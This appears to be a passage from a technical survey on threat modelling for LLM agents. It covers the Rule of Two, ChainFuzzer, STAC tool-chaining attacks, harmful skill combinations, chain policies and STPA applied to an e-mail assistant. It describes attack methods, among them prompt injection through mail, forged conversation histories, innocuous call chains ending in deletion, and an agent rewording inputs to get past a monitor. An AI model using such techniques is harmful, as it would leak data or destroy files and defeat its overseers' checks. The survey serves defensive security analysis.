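Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this case by widening two of the conditions. It broadens private data to "sensitive systems or private data", and the ability to send data out to the ability to "change state or communicate externally". An agent may meet at most two of the three conditions in a session unless a person or another reliable check supervises it. For an e-mail agent, Meta suggests accepting mail only from trusted senders, removing access to sensitive data, or limiting outgoing mail to trusted recipients or drafts that a person has approved.

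Meta's rule also has a gap. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison objects that the rule treats untrusted input combined with the ability to change state as safe, although this combination can do harm without access to sensitive systems. An exception for this combination would fix the problem, but the rule would no longer be a simple "rule of two".

The fallback to human approval is also weak. Willison quotes an Anthropic study in which 1,053 paid testers each got one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary approval requests, and only 13.6% refused it. Claude Code's automatic check would have blocked 89% of these commands.

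Data can leak without any hostile text. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) includes 146 test tasks about data that crosses boundaries. In some, a user asks an agent to create an online document summarising a project's settings and mail the link to colleagues. The settings contain passwords, which end up in the document. Neither rule covers this, because no untrusted content is involved.

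### ChainFuzzer

ChainFuzzer looks for dangerous tool combinations in an agent's code and, unlike ClawAudit's static rules, confirms them by running the agent. In *ChainFuzzer*, Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026) tested it on 20 popular open-source agent applications, which had 998 tools in total and ran on GPT-5.1.

| Step | What ChainFuzzer does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find dangerous tools | Looks for tools whose inputs can reach a risky function, such as one that runs a command | 199 tools |
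| 2. Trace backwards | Finds other tools that could supply those inputs | 2,388 candidate chains |
| 3. Make the agent follow the chain | Writes a request, runs the agent, compares its calls with the chain and repairs the request | 2,213 reliable requests |
| 4. Confirm the harm | Inserts a test attack and checks whether it reaches the risky function | 365 vulnerabilities in 19 applications |

The search is practical because it starts from the dangerous tools. An average application had 50 tools, which allow 127,550 sequences of up to three calls, but only about 119 candidate chains.

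In step 2, ChainFuzzer connects two tools if one returns something the other accepts, such as a web address, or if one saves data to a file or database that the other can read. This produces too many chains, so a language model discards those that an agent would be unlikely to follow in a realistic task. The researchers checked 200 of the remaining chains by hand and found that every link was real in 183 of them (91.5%). They did not check the discarded chains, which is a weakness, because an attacker has no reason to stick to realistic tasks.

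In step 3, ChainFuzzer accepts a request when the agent follows the whole chain five times in a row. In step 4, it places the test attack either in the user's request or in outside content, depending on where the chain begins. If the model refuses, ChainFuzzer changes the form of the attack and tries again.

Of the 365 vulnerabilities, 302 (83%) needed several tools and 63 needed only one. When Wu and colleagues switched off the step that finds chains, ChainFuzzer found 63. They conclude that testing one tool at a time would miss most of the vulnerabilities. That is true if each route through the tools counts as a vulnerability, but they didn't compare ChainFuzzer with a separate single-tool tester, and the result doesn't show that every tool in the 302 chains was safe on its own. There were only 199 dangerous tools, so some must have appeared in more than one finding. A reviewer who saw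 that a tool runs any command it receives could object to it without tracing a chain, and Wu and colleagues' recommended fixes include limiting what such tools accept.

The user was the attacker in 225 cases. In the other 140, which are more relevant to the mail assistant, outside content carried the attack. ChainFuzzer would probably still miss the contract leak, because sending an ordinary e-mail is not one of the risky functions it looks for. Those functions run commands or code, make web requests, query databases or fill in page templates.

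### STAC

ChainFuzzer's targets are technical, but a chain of ordinary office tasks can also do damage. *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who has an agent compress an important document, delete the original as a duplicate, and later clear out old archives. The last step deletes the only remaining copy, even though no data leaks and no outside text is involved.

STAC (Sequential Tool Attack Chaining) uses language models to create such attacks. One model plans two to six tool calls, all of which must look harmless except the last. Another runs the calls in a test environment and repairs any that fail, and a third writes innocent requests that lead to them. The agent under test receives a conversation history in which it seems to have made the early calls, though it didn't. An attacking model then has up to three turns to get the agent to make the final call.

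Li and colleagues tested eight models of the GPT-4.1 generation on 483 cases. By the third turn, the attacks had succeeded in 91.2% of cases on average (range 77.8% to 95.0%). These models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

On 390 of the cases, STAC succeeded 95.1% of the time, while a single request for the same goal succeeded 72.8% of the time. The sequence raised the success rate, but most of the goals could be achieved without it. The attacker in these tests also knew what data and tools the environment contained. On 32 tasks with real tool servers, where the attacker had to discover this, the success rate was 35.5% with prepared chains and 12.5% without them. Those rates represent only about eleven successes and four successes.

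Defences in the agent's instructions helped only for a while. Telling GPT-4.1 to weigh harms and benefits before each call cut the attacks' first-turn success rate from 87.4% to 58.6%, but the rate rose to 86.7% by the third turn. Safety guidelines that the researchers derived from earlier attacks held up better, with a success rate of 78.1%.

STAC assumes an attacker who can talk to the agent directly and supply a false history. An outside sender can't do either with the mail assistant, so the results apply more to a dishonest employee or a stolen account than to a stranger's e-mail.

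### Skills that are harmful together

Many agents load skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and functions for a type of task. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, June 2026) tested three ways one skill's output can make another dangerous. An attack counted as successful only if it changed something in the simulated environment, not if the model merely described the action.

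| Mechanism | Design | Rate without the combination | Rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability flow: one skill finds a target and another acts on it | 150 cases, nine models | 0% with the first skill only, 1.4% with the second only | 33.6% |
| Trust transfer: a review skill vouches for a harmful installation | 401 trials for each of five models | 1.1% | 83.9% |
| Authorisation confusion: the agent takes advice for approval | 118 cases, ten models | 15.7% with unrelated context | 34.0% |

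The contrast in the first row partly results from the scoring. A trial succeeds only if the agent finds a target with one skill and acts on that same target with the other, which is hardly possible with one skill missing. Agents often combined the skills without being told to, which is the more interesting result. Telling them to use both skills raised the success rate only slightly, to 35.9%.

In the trust transfer test, the item being installed is itself harmful, so a good enough review of it could catch the problem. The test does show that a review skill can make the agent less careful. In the authorisation test, a task description related to the decision raised risky approvals to 27.0% without any second skill. Adding the advisory skill accounts for the remaining seven points.

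Results varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. For capability flow, the rate was 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 91.5% for DeepSeek-V4. Yet Opus 4.5 accepted every harmful installation that the review skill had endorsed, while Opus 4.6 accepted 25%. So a team can't assume that a model that resists one kind of combination will resist the others, and it should repeat these tests when it changes models. Xie and colleagues note that their simulated environments leave out the policies and operational noise of real systems.

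### Policies for a whole chain

A policy can rule out a combination of tools regardless of what the model does, whereas testing shows how a particular model behaved. In the Microsoft proposal, every tool carries a policy in a standard format, and software calculates a policy for the whole chain by taking the strictest setting of each part. The table applies this to the database and planning tools from the earlier example.

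| Part of the policy | Rule for the chain | Database tool | Planning tool | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of data | Highest | Confidential | Internal | Confidential |
| Access enforcement | Strictest | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict |
| Least privilege | Strictest | Restrict | Not set | Restrict |
| Longest session | Shortest | 24 hours | 48 hours | 24 hours |

Sensitivity has four levels: public, internal, confidential and restricted. In the default mode, the system rejects a chain if any tool has clearance below the chain's level, so it rejects this one before the agent starts. A looser mode still treats the data as confidential but lets the planning tool take part, so it would allow the harm in the example. In both modes, a chain that handles confidential data can't include a tool that sends data out.

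If one tool in a chain is banned from sending data out, the ban applies to the whole chain. The chain may run only in network zones that every tool permits, so checking tools in pairs can miss a conflict. If three tools permit zones A and B, B and C, and A and C respectively, each pair has a zone in common, but all three do not.

Adding a tool can never loosen a chain's policy, because each rule takes a maximum, a minimum or an overlap. Schneider and colleagues calculated the result for every combination of 16 policies, which governed 32 tools.

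| Combinations | Total | Blocked in default mode | Blocked in looser mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of policies | 120 | 79.2% | 42.5% |
| Triples of policies | 560 | 95.5% | 60.5% |

Nobody established how many of the blocked combinations were dangerous, so these figures are not detection rates. They depend mostly on how the tools' policies are spread across the four levels. In this catalogue, the policy for sending e-mail is incompatible with every other policy, so the mail assistant could not exist. Schneider and colleagues accept some excess blocking because a company can notice and correct it but can't undo a leak.

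A second phase tracks the data the agent actually reads. In one scenario, an agent reads public documents and product prices, then confidential salary records. The system then blocks an upload to the cloud and ends the session. But under the published rules, the first phase should have rejected this session at the start, because the database tool is rated confidential and the upload tool sends data out. To allow such sessions, a company would have to loosen the first phase and rely more on the second.

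The method is still useful for threat enumeration because each rejection lists the conflicting policies, which gives the team a specific combination to examine. But the sensitivity levels describe only how secret data is, so a team would also need labels for who wrote it to find the sequences in which a stranger's text leads to a deletion.

### New tools, unseen effects and false alarms

Adding an eleventh tool to ten creates 353 new sequences of up to three calls. Under the chain policies, a reviewer only needs to examine what the new tool contributes, as long as its policy is accurate and stays accurate. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recommends new approval whenever a tool's description changes, and separate controls for each data flow, not just for each installed tool server.

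Some effects also occur where the system can't observe them. AGATE checks calls as the agent's software passes them to a tool, but a remote service may act later. In one set of runs, an effect appeared about 25 seconds after the tool had finished, and the system recorded no event for it.

AGATE also shows how hard it is to track data by its content. It compares the text in an outgoing call with text the agent read earlier. In a test on eleven harmless file-processing scenarios, it issued eight denials across six of them. Five blocked legitimate reuse of text, two came from mistaken matches on file names, and one correctly applied the configured rule. In a separate scenario, AGATE denied a call, but the agent then used reworded inputs to reach a simulated tool that permanently deletes mail. A looser comparison might have caught the rewording, but it would also have blocked more of the summaries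 and reports that people use agents to write.

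## Analysing an agent system as a structure of control

A team can also begin with the harm it wants to prevent and work back to the actions that could cause it. Safety engineers do this for aircraft and self-driving cars with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its premise, according to *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), is that accidents can come from unsafe interactions between parts that have not failed. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) reports that researchers have only recently begun to apply STPA to the most capable AI systems.

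### Accidents without a failed part

One of the handbook's examples involves car ferries in Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. Cars parked on a ferry move with their engines off, so the devices disabled the rental cars on board. Although the devices and the ferries had all worked as designed, the ferries were stuck until enough tow trucks arrived.

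Older methods divide a system into components, analyse each one and combine the results. Leveson and Thomas argue that this works only if the components act independently and behave the same alone as they do together, there are no feedback loops, and the analyst can examine the interactions in pairs. The mail assistant fails at least the last two conditions, because it has feedback loops through memory and tool results, and the contract leak involves more than two components.

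Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, extended the method to security under the name STPA-Sec. They argue that safety and security professionals share the task of preventing losses. STPA-Sec therefore focuses less on the threat that sets off a loss and more on the structure that let the system get into a vulnerable state. For the contract leak, an analyst would spend less time on the hostile e-mail and more on why a planner that reads strangers' mail can send out contracts. The steps are the same as in ordinary STPA, except that the analyst also considers deliberate interference when explaining how an action could become unsafe.

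### Losses and hazards

The analysis has four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure.
3. Find the unsafe control actions.
4. Find the loss scenarios that explain them.

A loss is anything the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss in the worst circumstances. This separates what designers can control from what they can't. The operators of a nuclear plant can prevent a release of radioactive material, which is a hazard, but they can't control which way the wind blows afterwards.

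For the mail assistant, one loss is that a rival learns the company's prices, and another is that a customer takes its business elsewhere. Two hazards could lead to them:

- **H1:** Confidential information is in a message to somebody who has no right to it.
- **H2:** A customer lacks correct information about an order.

Neither hazard mentions a component. Leveson and Thomas insist on this because naming one, as in "the mail tool leaks", would steer the team towards one cause before it had looked for others. They also recommend keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards. Inverting each hazard gives a constraint the system must satisfy, for example that confidential information goes only to people entitled to it.

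### The control structure

A control structure shows who gives orders to whom and what they learn about the results. It consists of loops, and the loop for sending a message looks like this:

| Part of the loop | Role | In the mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Decides what to do | Planner |
| Control action | An order from the controller | The call to the mail tool (F5) |
| Controlled process | Carries out the order | Tool runner, which sends the message (F10) |
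| Feedback | Information about the result | The tool's result (F6) |
| Process model | What the controller takes to be true | The planner's picture of who wants what sent to whom, built from F3, F4, F6 and F8 |

A controller with a false process model can give a disastrous order while working as designed. When the Mars Polar Lander extended its legs, the landing sensors gave false signals. Engineers knew about these signals, but they weren't in the software requirements. The software treated the signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

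The vertical position of each part shows its authority. Orders go down, feedback goes up, and any other information can travel sideways. The user is above the planner, so the request (F4) goes down. The outside sender has no authority over the planner, so their mail (F3) comes in from the side. A data flow diagram shows both F3 and F4 as arrows into the planner. The control structure also shows their difference in authority, which makes prompt injection easy to describe: the planner treats information from the side as an order from above.

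The drawing also shows a gap in the feedback to the user. The tool runner sends nothing directly to the user, who learns what the assistant has sent only from the planner's reply. An email that can make the planner send a contract may also make it leave this out of its reply. A list of sent messages that goes directly from the tool runner to the user would close this gap.

### Four ways to send a message unsafely

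An unsafe control action is one that leads to a hazard in a particular context. There are four ways this can happen, and the analyst tries each of them on every control action. For "send message", the results could be:

| Way of being unsafe | Unsafe case | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The planner sends nothing although a shipment is late and the user has asked it to tell the customer | H2 |
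| Given when harmful | The planner sends a confidential contract to somebody who has no right to it | H1 |
| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The planner sends a delivery date before the supplier has confirmed it | H2 |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The planner stops sending daily updates before the shipment arrives | H2 |

The last row makes sense only if the user has asked for a series of updates and the analyst treats the series as one continuing action. A single message has no duration, so nobody can stop it too soon. An analyst who instead treats "start the updates" and "stop the updates" as two separate actions would record the same problem as a stop order given too early.

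Each of these ways can produce several cases. If an action has settings, Leveson and Thomas advise checking whether they could be too low, too high or in the wrong direction. They have in mind the strength and direction of an aircraft's braking, but the same check applies to a message. The planner could put too little in it, attach too much, or send it to the wrong address.

Under the handbook's method, the analyst also ignores existing safeguards at this point. Even if the company already checks outgoing mail, the contract case stays on the list, because the check may fail. This suits security well, since an attacker will look for circumstances in which the check fails.

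Leveson and Thomas describe the four ways as "provably complete". That applies to the ways an action can be unsafe, but it doesn't guarantee that the analyst has listed every action or thought of every context. An analyst who never considers whether a customer is allowed to see a particular contract will miss the leak even after going through all four ways.

### From the message back to a flow

The fourth step asks why an unsafe case could occur. For the contract, the trace runs backwards:

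1. The planner called the mail tool (F5) because it took the contract to be something the user wanted sent.
2. It got that impression from an instruction in its input.
3. The instruction came from the document store (F3), and nothing in the text showed that a stranger had written it.

The trace leads to F3, which delivers text without a reliable record of its author. The team can now require the document store to label each text in that flow with its author. This label alone won't stop a model from following the instruction, so the team also needs a check outside the model that compares each message with what its recipient is allowed to see.

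The same unsafe case can arise without an attacker. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send the customer in Lyon its delivery terms. The document store returns another customer's contract because the wording is similar, and the planner attaches it. The author's name would not help here, because the company wrote both documents, but the check on recipients would stop this message as well as the stranger's.

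The handbook also has analysts look for correct instructions that go wrong after they are issued. For example, the planner might name the right customer, but the company's directory might still list an employee who has left to join a rival.

Beginners find writing scenarios the hardest step. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal way of writing them, partly because new practitioners may get stuck and partly so that reviewers can find gaps. The step is difficult for an agent system partly because a control structure emphasises orders and feedback, while tracing a scenario depends on flows of text. *A data flow based extension of the system theoretic process analysis* adds these flows to STPA-Sec and reportedly identifies more problems with information.

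### From losses to rules for tools

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses STPA to derive rules that software can enforce on an agent's tool calls. Its example is a calendar agent with three tools, which list events, change an event and send e-mail. A user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a meeting with a colleague. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in its message to the colleague, even though nobody attacked the agent and every tool worked correctly.

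Analysts start with the people affected, list what each of them values, and define a loss for each value. From these losses, they work out which behaviour could cause harm, write requirements, and turn those into precise rules.

| | Privacy | Timely news |
|---|---|---|
| Who values it | The user | The other people at the meeting |
| Loss | Private information leaks | News of a change arrives late |
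| Requirement | Notifications contain only essential details unless the user authorises more | The agent promptly tells everybody at the meeting about a change |
| Rule for the tools | No e-mail may contain data that is private to its recipient | After every change to an event, an e-mail must go to each person attending |

The privacy rule limits data flows, and the rule about timely news governs the order of tool calls. By default, an event's details are hidden from anyone who isn't attending. This default is clever because it lets the software protect a medical appointment without recognising that the title is medical.

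Software outside the agent would check each tool call before it runs. It could block a flow, require it, allow it without asking, or have the user confirm it. To make this possible, Doshi and colleagues would extend MCP so that tool servers must label what each tool can do, how confidential its data is and whether its output is trustworthy.

Following one rule can prevent the agent from following another. They suggest that a cautious developer could forbid e-mail once the agent has listed the user's events. But the agent will normally have to list the events to find a conflict, so this would also block the notification that the other rule requires. A less restrictive option they mention is to hide unrelated events from the agent before it writes the message.

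To test the idea, they described the agent, its tools and the rules in Alloy, a logic-based modelling language. The Alloy software examined every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. Without the rules, it quickly found sequences in which private data ended up in an outside e-mail. With the rules and the user's confirmations in place, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule an event and tell the participants.

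This is good evidence that the rules are consistent with a useful agent, but the test did not run an agent. In the model, every piece of data already has a label, whereas a real system would have to decide whether a sentence written by a language model derives from the private appointment. AGATE's mistaken matches showed how hard that is. Doshi and colleagues have yet to build the software that intercepts calls. They also plan to measure how many risky interactions the process covers in real tools, how much it reduces the agent's usefulness, and whether users tire of confirming things.

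The paper's example also leaves out much of STPA, since it goes from losses to requirements without checking each tool call for the four ways a control action can be unsafe. Checking "change an event" this way would soon show that an agent could move an important meeting it should have left alone. The paper mentions this danger, but neither of its two sample requirements covers it.

### The cost, and help from language models

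STPA produces a lot of documentation, even for a small system. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system with 5 components and 20 control actions. Each action can be unsafe in four ways, which gives 20 × 4 = 80 unsafe actions. Each of those can have four types of loss scenario, which gives 80 × 4 = 320 scenarios.

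By this count, the number of scenarios grows in proportion to the number of control actions, at 16 for each, rather than exponentially as they warn. The mail assistant has four control actions: the user's request, the planner's two tool calls and its order to store a note. That makes 64 scenarios, close to the 66 questions of STRIDE per element. The true number could be higher or lower, because some ways don't apply to some actions and others produce several cases.

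The growth is modest compared with the number of tool sequences because STPA examines one action at a time. STPA can still describe compositional threats, since the context of an action may include earlier actions. In the STAC example, the unsafe action is "the agent deletes an archive that holds the only copy of a document". But the analyst has to think of that context, because the four ways an action can be unsafe don't supply it.

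Language models can do some of the writing. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used GPT-4o to help analyse a simple app that recommends hiking trails. They considered 20 kinds of stakeholder, from hikers to local businesses, and identified 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. Deriving the hazards from the losses took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. The model then helped merge the hazards into 50, while a person decided how finely to divide them.

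The analysis cost little money and produced useful findings, including some the researchers say they wouldn't have expected, such as the application recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas. The later steps also revealed a weakness in a safeguard the researchers had just designed, because nothing made sure that anybody looked at the dashboard they had added for monitoring the application.

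Fifty hazards is still at least five times what the handbook recommends, and some aren't hazards as the handbook defines them. "System lacks a centralized dashboard", for instance, describes a missing part. Hong and colleagues designed controls for only three of the 50. They found that the analysis soon became unmanageable and that people still had to judge which results mattered. Their paper argues for an approach and gives one worked example, so it has no figures on how many important hazards the model missed.

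Raeisdanaei and colleagues had GPT-4o generate unsafe actions and loss scenarios for the handbook's example of an aircraft braking system. People familiar with STPA judged 39 of 50 unsafe actions (78%) and 49 of 50 loss scenarios (98%) to be correct and useful. The second figure overstates the quality of the scenarios, because 22 of the 50 used hazards from unrelated systems that the researchers had given the model. The annotators rated all 22 correct and useful, including one based on a communication error that stops a satellite from collecting scientific data.

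### An analysis tool that analyses itself

A tool that uses a language model for STPA is also a system with components that can interact badly. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, applied STPA to their own. Its controllers are the language model, a set of automatic checks, a part that compares the results of several models, a gate that decides whether a report may go out, and the engineer in charge. The analysis found these hazards, among others:

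- The tool makes a call to the model without logging it.
- The model's version changes between runs without anybody noticing.
- The tool e-mails a report although the checks have found errors that nobody has resolved.
- Somebody tampers with the description of the system, and the altered text steers the analysis.

The tampered description is prompt injection against the threat modeller. A supplier describing its own product could hide an instruction in the description to leave out certain hazards, and the customer would get a reassuring report. The tool therefore treats descriptions as untrusted data. The hazards led to eight rules, including one that blocks the e-mailed report until the errors are gone or an engineer overrides the block with a written reason.

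The fullest published run, with Claude Opus 4.8, produced 15 hazards and 156 unsafe control actions. The software creates an empty slot for each way that each control action could be unsafe, and the model must fill the slot or explain why it doesn't apply. This is a sensible use of ordinary code, because it prevents the model from skipping cases. But the model filled all 156 slots and marked none as inapplicable. Some of the entries are probably padding, since a one-off action such as sending a report can't stop too soon.

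The slots also depend on a control structure that the model itself draws. Given the same description, GPT-4o produced 48 slots (12 control actions) and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 248 (62 control actions). The software guarantees that every action on the list is covered, but it can't check whether the list is complete.

Tetteh and colleagues searched the results for key phrases to see whether the models had rediscovered the eight rules from the tool's description. A pair of Claude models covered all eight, while a weaker pair covered three. Wording affects this measure. When the researchers expanded the description from 227 words to 490 without adding any components, the count in one test rose from three to eight. The researchers consider an independent assessment by safety engineers the most important missing check.

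### Accidents and attacks

An attack tree starts from an attacker's goal, but STPA starts from a loss, whatever its cause, so the same unsafe case can cover both accidents and attacks. Here are the four cases for "send message" again, each with one accidental cause and one attack.

| Unsafe case | An accident | An attack |
|---|---|---|
| The customer hears nothing about a delay | The planner's search misses the supplier's mail | A stranger's mail claims that somebody has already told the customer |
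| A contract goes to the wrong person | The document store returns a similar file | A stranger's mail asks for the contract |
| A date goes out before it is certain | The planner mistakes an estimate for a promise | A forged mail from the supplier gives a false date |
| The daily updates stop too soon | The planner mistakes part of the shipment for all of it | A stranger's mail reports that the shipment has arrived |

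A search for data theft alone would miss three of the four attacks, because they steal nothing. Any list that starts with an attacker would leave out the accidents, which may well be more common than attacks in an office where most correspondents are honest.

The method doesn't show which of these failures an attacker can cause. To find out, the team has to trace a path from somewhere the attacker can reach, such as F1. STPA lists the contract leak for both the open and closed versions of the assistant. In the closed version, a stranger's mail can't cause the leak by itself, though a confusion between two files still can. This difference between the versions appears only in the scenarios, and only if the analyst asks who wrote the text that each planner reads.

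Young and Leveson would reply that the vulnerable state deserves attention whoever exploits it. That is a good reason to keep accidents on the list, and a check on recipients helps against both accidents and attacks. The argument is less useful to a team that can fix only three things before launch, because an attacker who finds an email that works can send it every day, while a mix-up between files might happen once a year.

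Leveson and Thomas, who developed and teach STPA, report that in many comparisons it found every scenario that older methods found, and more, while taking less time and money. The comparisons they list are with safety techniques such as fault trees, and don't show how STPA would compare with attack path tracing on an agent system.

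## How complete the methods are, and how that is measured

Leveson and Thomas compare STPA with older methods, but the comparison doesn't show how much they all miss. Tuma (2018), in *Towards Efficiency and Quality Assurance in Threat Analysis of Software Systems*, calls a threat analysis complete when it has identified and documented every existing threat to the system and its assets. Nobody can check this directly, because that would require a full list of the threats, which would make the analysis unnecessary.

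### Three yardsticks

Researchers instead measure coverage, the share of a reference set of threats that a method or framework addresses. They use three kinds of reference set.

| Reference set | What earns a point | What the score leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A published list | The method raises an entry on the list | Threats that aren't on the list, and routes from one entry to another |
| Other analysts' findings | The method finds a threat that they found | Threats that everybody overlooked |
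| Known vulnerabilities | The method points to a flaw that really exists | Flaws nobody has found yet, and harm that needs no flaw |

The test of ClawAudit used known vulnerabilities from OpenClaw's security advisories. Most other evaluations use experts' findings. But Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) point out in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* that experts may disagree, work at different levels of detail or miss threats themselves.

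Comparing two analysts' lists can give a rough estimate of how many threats both missed. Suppose one analyst finds 20 threats in the mail assistant, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second analyst has found half of the first one's threats. If they worked independently, the second has probably found about half of all the threats, so there are about 30 in total. Together they have found 25, so about five are missing. But two analysts with the same training are likely to miss the same things. If both go component by component, neither may list the contract leak, and the estimate won't account for it.

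Every measure of completeness also depends on how people count threats. If a team records a forged email and the leak it causes as one attack path, that entry may score one point or three against the same reference set, depending on the counting rule.

### Three methods on a mail-processing system

In July 2026 Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues used a published list to compare three methods on the business system described earlier, which reads customers' e-mails and writes market reports. They started with 337 papers, found eight suitable methods and chose three:

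- **AIaaS** (AI-as-a-Service) lists STRIDE threats for four groups of assets: data, models, environment and processes.
- **ADMIn** (Attacks on Dataset, Model and Input) starts from the three places in its name where an attacker can strike.
- **ThreatFinderAI** is a software tool. It adds AI assets such as prompts to a data flow diagram, takes threats from catalogues including MITRE ATLAS, and builds attack graphs.

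The researchers analysed only the four of the system's ten processes that use generative AI, along with the flows into and out of those four. Their benchmark was OWASP's Top 10 for language model applications, which is a different list from the Top 10 for agents.

| OWASP category | AIaaS | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Not found | Four processes | Four processes |
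| Sensitive information disclosure | Four processes | Three outgoing flows | Four processes, three outgoing flows |
| Data and model poisoning | Four processes, five incoming flows | Four processes, five incoming flows | Five incoming flows, three outgoing flows |
| Unbounded consumption (overuse of computing resources) | Two processes | Two processes | Two processes |
| Supply chain | Not found | Not found | Not found |
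| Improper output handling | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Excessive agency | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| System prompt leakage | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Misinformation | Not found | Not found | Not found |

The tenth category, weaknesses in the numerical indexes used for document search, didn't apply to this system. AIaaS found three of the other nine, and the other two methods found four each. Surprisingly, AIaaS missed prompt injection, even though the system was built to read mail from strangers.

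Two of the gaps matter especially for cross-boundary threats. Improper output handling means other software uses a model's output without checking it, and excessive agency means the model can do more than its task requires. In both cases, a model's text turns into an action, as happens at F5 and F10 in the mail assistant. A team using any of these methods would have found ways for hostile text to get in, but the method would not have prompted them to ask what the text could do next. Some of the gaps may reflect caution, though, because the researchers left a category empty whenever the match was unclear.

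The comparison scored methods against a flat list of threats. For example, an instruction hidden in a customer's PDF might pass through the stored records into a market report. A method that traced this route would score no higher than one that marked prompt injection at both ends without connecting them. ThreatFinderAI's attack graphs might be good at finding such routes, but this comparison could not have measured that.

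Seven members of the company's development team, who hadn't used the methods, then read a report on the results and rated the methods. ThreatFinderAI got the highest average rating on all seven questions, and all three methods did worst on threats that involve human behaviour. The findings the developers valued most were prompt injection, which one called "a real eye-opener", data poisoning and information disclosure.

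To adopt any of the methods, the developers wanted links to their ticketing system, clear ownership, short training sessions and templates such as checklists. This supports OWASP's case that simple lists help people get started, but it doesn't show that checklists find more threats. The template also doesn't have to be a flat list. Developers could use it to record where text from each outside source can end up.

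### Sixteen frameworks and 193 threats

A longer list of threats is a more demanding yardstick, and Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) used generative AI to write one for *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*. They first produced an 86-chapter technical description of multi-agent systems. For each component, integration boundary and operating pattern, they had a model identify threats from an attacker's perspective and explain how each differed from those already known for single AI systems without memory. This gave them about 1,700 candidate threats.

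A professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI then reviewed the candidates, and the researchers revised or removed those that were redundant, wrongly described or out of scope. The scoring used 193 main items in nine categories. Most of the reduction to 193 seems to come from grouping, because the paper still refers to about 1,700 threats after the review. The numbering under one item about workflows runs to 149 threats, while an item about approval has three, yet each item counts once in the scores.

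The list also reflects its origins by including material specific to NVIDIA, which has little place in a general security framework. One of the ten parts of the technical description is about NVIDIA's NeMo framework, and some threats concern particular NVIDIA products, such as its Triton server for running models.

The researchers scored 16 frameworks on every item. A score of 1 means minimal guidance, 2 means moderate or indirect coverage, and 3 means a direct and specific mitigation. Coverage is the share of items scored 2 or 3.

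| Framework | Publisher | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic Security Initiative | OWASP | 65.3% |
| Generative AI Responsible AI Toolkit | US Department of Defense | 62.2% |
| ATLAS | MITRE | 52.8% |
| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST | 48.7% |
| AI Accountability Framework | US Government Accountability Office | 40.9% |
| Responsible AI Guidelines | US Defense Innovation Unit | 6.2% |

The 65.3% coverage figure corresponds to 126 of the 193 items, and a framework that covered nothing would get 0%. Dividing the mean score by three instead could mislead, because the scale starts at 1 and a framework that covered nothing would still get 33.3%. With that method, OWASP's mean score of 1.798 would have given 59.9%.

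The abstract also states that no framework achieves majority coverage of any category. This can't be true of OWASP, which covers more than half of the whole list and so must cover more than half of at least one category. A chart caption in the same paper says instead that no category reaches the average score at which most frameworks give meaningful coverage, which is probably what the abstract was meant to say.

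A more serious problem is the low standard for counting an item as covered. The Government Accountability Office framework's entire 40.9% comes from scores of 2, although Nguyen and colleagues say the framework provides no specific technical controls. OWASP has a direct and specific mitigation for only 28 items, or 14.5%, which is a more useful figure for a team deciding what to build.

The weakest category was non-determinism, meaning that a model may act differently when given the same task again. Its mean score across the frameworks was 1.231. Data leakage came next at 1.340, followed by the exploitation of trust between agents at 1.369. Five items scored 1 in every framework:

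- attacks that exploit efficiency measures and limits on resources
- data leakage through the planning state of Monte Carlo tree search, a method that tries out many possible sequences of actions
- unpredictable plans from Monte Carlo tree search
- unpredictable plans from hierarchical task networks, which break a task into smaller ones
- other ways of exploiting trust between agents

The last item is a catch-all category, so it is hard to see how a framework could have covered it. Three of the others concern planning algorithms that the mail assistant doesn't use. The five gaps are therefore less alarming for an ordinary office agent than they sound.

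These scores show whether a document gives guidance on a threat, not whether a team using the document would find that threat in its own system. They also don't show whether lists or structured methods work better, because the OWASP entry combines five documents, including both a list (the Top 10) and a structured method (MAESTRO).

### Students and engineers using STRIDE

Experiments with people measure what analysts find. The best-known figures for STRIDE come from *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015). Over three years, 57 master's students worked in teams to analyse an online newspaper publishing system. The version in the third year had login and access controls.

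| | First two years | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 41 in 10 teams | 16 in 4 teams |
| Average time per team | 25 hours | 74 hours |
| Share of reported threats that were correct | 81% | 76% |
| Share of existing threats that the team found | 36% | 31% |

The teams overlooked about two thirds of the threats. In the first two years, one team overlooked two threats and another overlooked 52. Teams that spent more time didn't find more threats.

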